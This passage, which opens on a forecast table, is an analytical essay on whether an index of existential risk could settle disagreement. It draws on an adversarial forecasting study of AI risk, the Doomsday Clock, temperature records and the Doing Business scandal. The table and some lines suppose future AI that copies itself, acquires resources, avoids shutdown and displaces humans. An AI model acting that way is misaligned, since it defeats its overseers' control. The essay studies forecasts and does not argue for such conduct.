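| Question for 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
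|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers have been at war for a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| AI has solved novel mathematical problems | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
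| The American economy has grown by 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The question about evaluators did the most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9 percent. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake's would barely move, widening the gap from 22.7 to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael's would drop to 19.4 percent, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

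Blake gave the dangerous result a 15 percent chance, and Yael gave it 31.5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22 percent, which gives an average future gap of about 21.7 points, one point narrower than before. On the logarithmic scale they use to measure disagreement, the reduction is about 5 percent.

Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast is right. Under Yael's forecast of 31.5 percent, the average future gap is 22.7 points, the same as today's. People who reason consistently can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction, because they would already have moved. Yael expects no convergence on average, and Blake expects some only because Blake thinks the dangerous result is less likely. An index would have the same problem, since each side would expect future readings to support the view it already holds.

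An index would combine many indicators, but the researchers did not ask how participants would respond to several results at once, so the total effect could be larger than 5 percent. However, 15 of the 37 questions they analysed would on average widen the gap between the median pair, so adding indicators would not necessarily bring people closer together.

The answers also show why the two groups would struggle to agree on weights. The median sceptic's estimate would be ten times as high if the dangerous abilities were found as if they were not, but the median concerned participant's would be only a tenth higher, so no single weight would suit both. Each group was most interested in whether the people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would not change their estimates at all if leading safety researchers became less worried.

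Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 percent and the concerned at 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The difficulty of killing every last person explained only part of the gap between their risk estimates. For an AI disaster that killed more than 60 percent of humanity, the median estimate was still 32 percent among the concerned and 1 percent among the sceptics.

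Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on such arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. Both points seem fair, and no indicator available before the outcome could show how much weight each deserves.

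The study is strong evidence that the lack of a measure is not the main reason committed opponents disagree. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because the researchers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly. An index that neither Blake nor Yael would accept might well guide someone with no settled opinion.

### Agreeing on the method first

Opponents can sometimes agree on a method in advance. In adversarial collaborations, scholars who disagree work on a joint project and try to settle beforehand which data would count for or against each side. This is easiest when the question is narrow and both sides mean the same thing by it.

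Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk fails this condition because its usual definitions contain contested values. They trace the most influential approach to three beliefs: that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future can outweigh the needs of people alive today. Bostrom's definition includes a failure to reach full technological capacity, so a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would belong in the same category as one wiped out by nuclear war.

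Few people would group those two futures together. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that an unpopular moral view can be correct. But they argue that a field whose conclusions affect everyone should not depend on one such view, and that technical definitions can hide this dependence.

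The makers of an index could reply by publishing several versions under different definitions. Suppose a treaty would stop research into a dangerous technology forever. It would cut the chance of extinction this century from 5 to 2 percent, but raise the chance that humanity survives and permanently stagnates from 1 to 10 percent. An index of extinction alone would fall, while one that also counted stagnation would double, from 6 to 12 percent. Readers who saw both would know that the argument over the treaty was about the value of technological progress and did not require disagreement about the forecasts.

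Publishing several versions of the index is a good reply to the charge that an index hides value judgments, and it fits Cremer and Kemp's own recommendation to study extinction separately from the ethics of different futures. But it doesn't produce agreement about the treaty, because each side can quote the version it prefers. There would also be many versions, since three definitions, three time horizons and two assumptions about future policy would give 18.

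Another obstacle is that people can often guess what a method will produce. Since the 2022 tournament, anyone choosing a panel knows that specialists will probably give a higher figure for extinction than superforecasters, so agreeing on the panel comes close to agreeing on the answer. It is much harder to guess whether a panel's figure will rise or fall over the next ten years. Opponents might therefore find it easier to agree on a method for tracking changes in risk than on one for estimating its level.

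### The politics of the Doomsday Clock

Because a board sets the Doomsday Clock by judgement, critics can easily attribute its movements to politics. In *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (American Spectator, 2026), the sociologist Anne Hendershott accuses the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of routinely casting the United States as the main source of instability. She thinks the hands should have moved away from midnight after American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, which officials said had set the country's nuclear programme back by up to two years. She also objects to the Bulletin treating Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, as a danger.

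A rule for setting the Clock would not resolve either complaint. The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb and also made Iran's leaders more determined to get one. A missile shield could stop an attack, or prompt rivals to build more missiles. An index maker who included the shield would have to decide whether it raises or lowers the risk, which is what supporters of missile defence and supporters of arms control already disagree about.

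Hendershott's other evidence is a comparison by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In 2020, under President Trump, the board moved the hands forward and cited the lack of progress with North Korea, which had not tested a nuclear weapon for more than two years. In 2016, under President Obama, North Korea tested two, and the board made no comparable move. But the board did move the hands forward by 30 seconds in January 2017, after both tests, which weakens the comparison. It also cited Trump's statements about nuclear weapons, however, so his supporters could read even that move as political.

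In *The Trouble with Doomsday*, Rühle (2017), a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, says that the board moved the hands back early in Obama's presidency because it expected great things of him, and calls this advocacy instead of analysis. He says the hands moved several minutes, but in 2010 they moved only one, from five to six minutes to midnight. Expecting good policy is also a legitimate reason to lower an estimate of risk, if the estimate is meant to allow for what governments will do. But the board has never said whether the Clock is that kind of estimate, so nobody can tell whether the board was predicting what Obama would do or endorsing him.

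The Doomsday Clock's record makes crude partisan bias unlikely. Its hands have moved back eight times, six of them under Republican presidents, though all six moves came before 1992. They moved forward twice under President Clinton and twice under President Obama. A subtler bias is still possible. Rühle doubts, for example, that physicists and Nobel laureates in unrelated subjects know much about deterrence, and a board with different expertise might interpret the same events differently. A published rule would at least let outsiders check that the same event counted equally under every president.

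### What the temperature record settled

Global mean surface temperature is a useful test of whether people change their views once a measure exists, because few measures in politics are as widely accepted. Several research groups independently calculate it using data from weather stations, ships and buoys, and their results agree closely.

One of those groups, Berkeley Earth, began as almost exactly the experiment the argument calls for. The physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the existing records, set it up around 2010 to recalculate them. Part of its funding came from a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist who had also funded opponents of climate policy. Anthony Watts, a blogger who believed that badly placed weather stations had exaggerated the warming, said in March 2011 that he would accept the project's result even if it proved him wrong. That October the project reported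 that the land had warmed by about one degree Celsius since the 1950s, much as the other groups had found. Muller accepted the result, and by 2012 had concluded that people were causing the warming. Watts objected to the choice of period and to the release of the results before peer review, and remained a critic.

Watts's objections were not absurd, but he raised them after he knew the answer. Scholars in other fields also tend to adjust their views without giving them up. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of those who had worked with an opponent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said no one's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. These scholars rarely abandoned their original theories.

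The temperature record did settle part of the climate debate. Few participants now deny that the world has warmed, and most of the argument is about how much harm the warming will do and what to spend on preventing it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every government accepted goals stated in degrees. A shared measure also lets people bet on their beliefs. In 2005 the climate scientist James Annan bet two Russian solar physicists $10,000 that the years 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003, and he won.

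The dispute over policy continued anyway. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 2020 Pew Research Center poll in which 85 percent of American Democrats and Democratic leaners, but only 39 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners, called protecting the environment a top priority. The question was broader than climate change, but a gap that size is hard to explain by doubts about temperature measurements. People can accept the same measurements and still disagree about how much to sacrifice for later generations, or how far to trust governments with new powers.

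An index of existential risk would also be harder to accept than a temperature, because no instrument can measure it. A closer comparison is the social cost of carbon, the American government's estimate of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, which depends on a model of the future and on value judgements. The estimate has changed with the administration, from around $50 under Obama to below $10 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. Much of the fall under Trump came from counting only damage inside the United States and giving less weight to damage in the distant future. Each administration could defend the choices behind its estimate.

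### When the measure becomes a target

If people accepted an index, they would use it, which could make it less accurate. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to manage the economy through the money supply, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, as saying that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about schools and police forces. Campbell's law adds that pressure to meet a target corrupts the activity being measured, as when teachers drill pupils for a test and neglect the rest of the subject.

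Goodhart's law and Campbell's law could both affect an index of existential risk that counts laboratory accidents. Suppose laboratories have 50 dangerous accidents a year and report 40 percent of them, so the index counts 20. A government then promises to halve the count, and laboratories learn that reporting accidents gets them into trouble. If they now report only 20 percent, the count falls to 10 even though there are still 50 accidents, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Campbell's law applies if the danger itself grows because staff no longer learn from accidents that their colleagues have hidden.

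Something similar happened with the World Bank's *Doing Business* index, which ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments competed to climb it. In 2012 President Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and by the last edition it had reached 28th. Some of the reforms were surely real. But the researchers studied only the largest business city in most countries, and only two cities in the most populous ones, so a government could improve its rank without changing much for companies elsewhere.

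The Bank's own staff also altered the data. In 2020 the Bank suspended the index after employees reported irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan across two editions. A law firm hired by the Bank concluded that senior officials had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. China stayed in 78th place when it should have fallen to 85th. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

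Governments would be less tempted to manipulate a single figure for the whole world than a ranking, because no government's reputation would depend on it alone. For the same reason, the figure would put little pressure on any government to act. That pressure would come from the parts of the index about particular countries, companies or laboratories, and those parts would need the most protection from manipulation. The index's makers would have interests too. An organisation that raises money to prevent catastrophes might be reluctant to report that the danger had halved, and one that depends on governments might not want to report that it had doubled. *Doing Business* suggests that an index needs independent funding and outside access to its raw data, however good its formula is.

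### Figures that show where people disagree

Ezra Karger makes a more modest case for publishing figures. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people in congressional hearings and policy workshops assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely say how large. With published probabilities, someone can say that they are much less worried than the experts, or that the forecasters have missed something important. Karger said both groups might be wrong, "but we can at least start from here".

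People can agree on a verbal description of a risk while disagreeing about its probability, and asking them for numbers reveals the disagreement. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, told a conference in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). Two officials could sign a statement containing that phrase even if one thought the danger four times as likely as the other did. Tetlock added that prominent experts have little incentive to be more exact, because they can be proved wrong if they give a number. An institution that asked every expert for a figure would remove the option of staying vague.

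A single number can also hide how little is known. In CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, Lohn gives the example of a die with a star on one face and three other faces that might also have stars. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and a single figure would hide that range. Lohn thinks that most uncertainty about AI is of this kind, and recommends methods that state both bounds. Two people with very different best guesses might accept the same bounds, and could then look for evidence that would narrow them.

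Karger also concedes that a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number" from strangers, and would rather know which mechanisms the forecasters think matter. The adversarial collaboration provided that information. The sceptics' median forecasts showed that they expected very powerful AI this century and saw a 30 percent chance of severe harm from it over the next thousand years. Before the collaboration, an observer could have supposed that they thought AI was harmless or expected it to stay weak.

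The sceptics and the concerned group also showed some agreement about policy. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one wrote that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 percent chance. Someone who holds that view can support the same precautions as the concerned group without settling whose probability is right.
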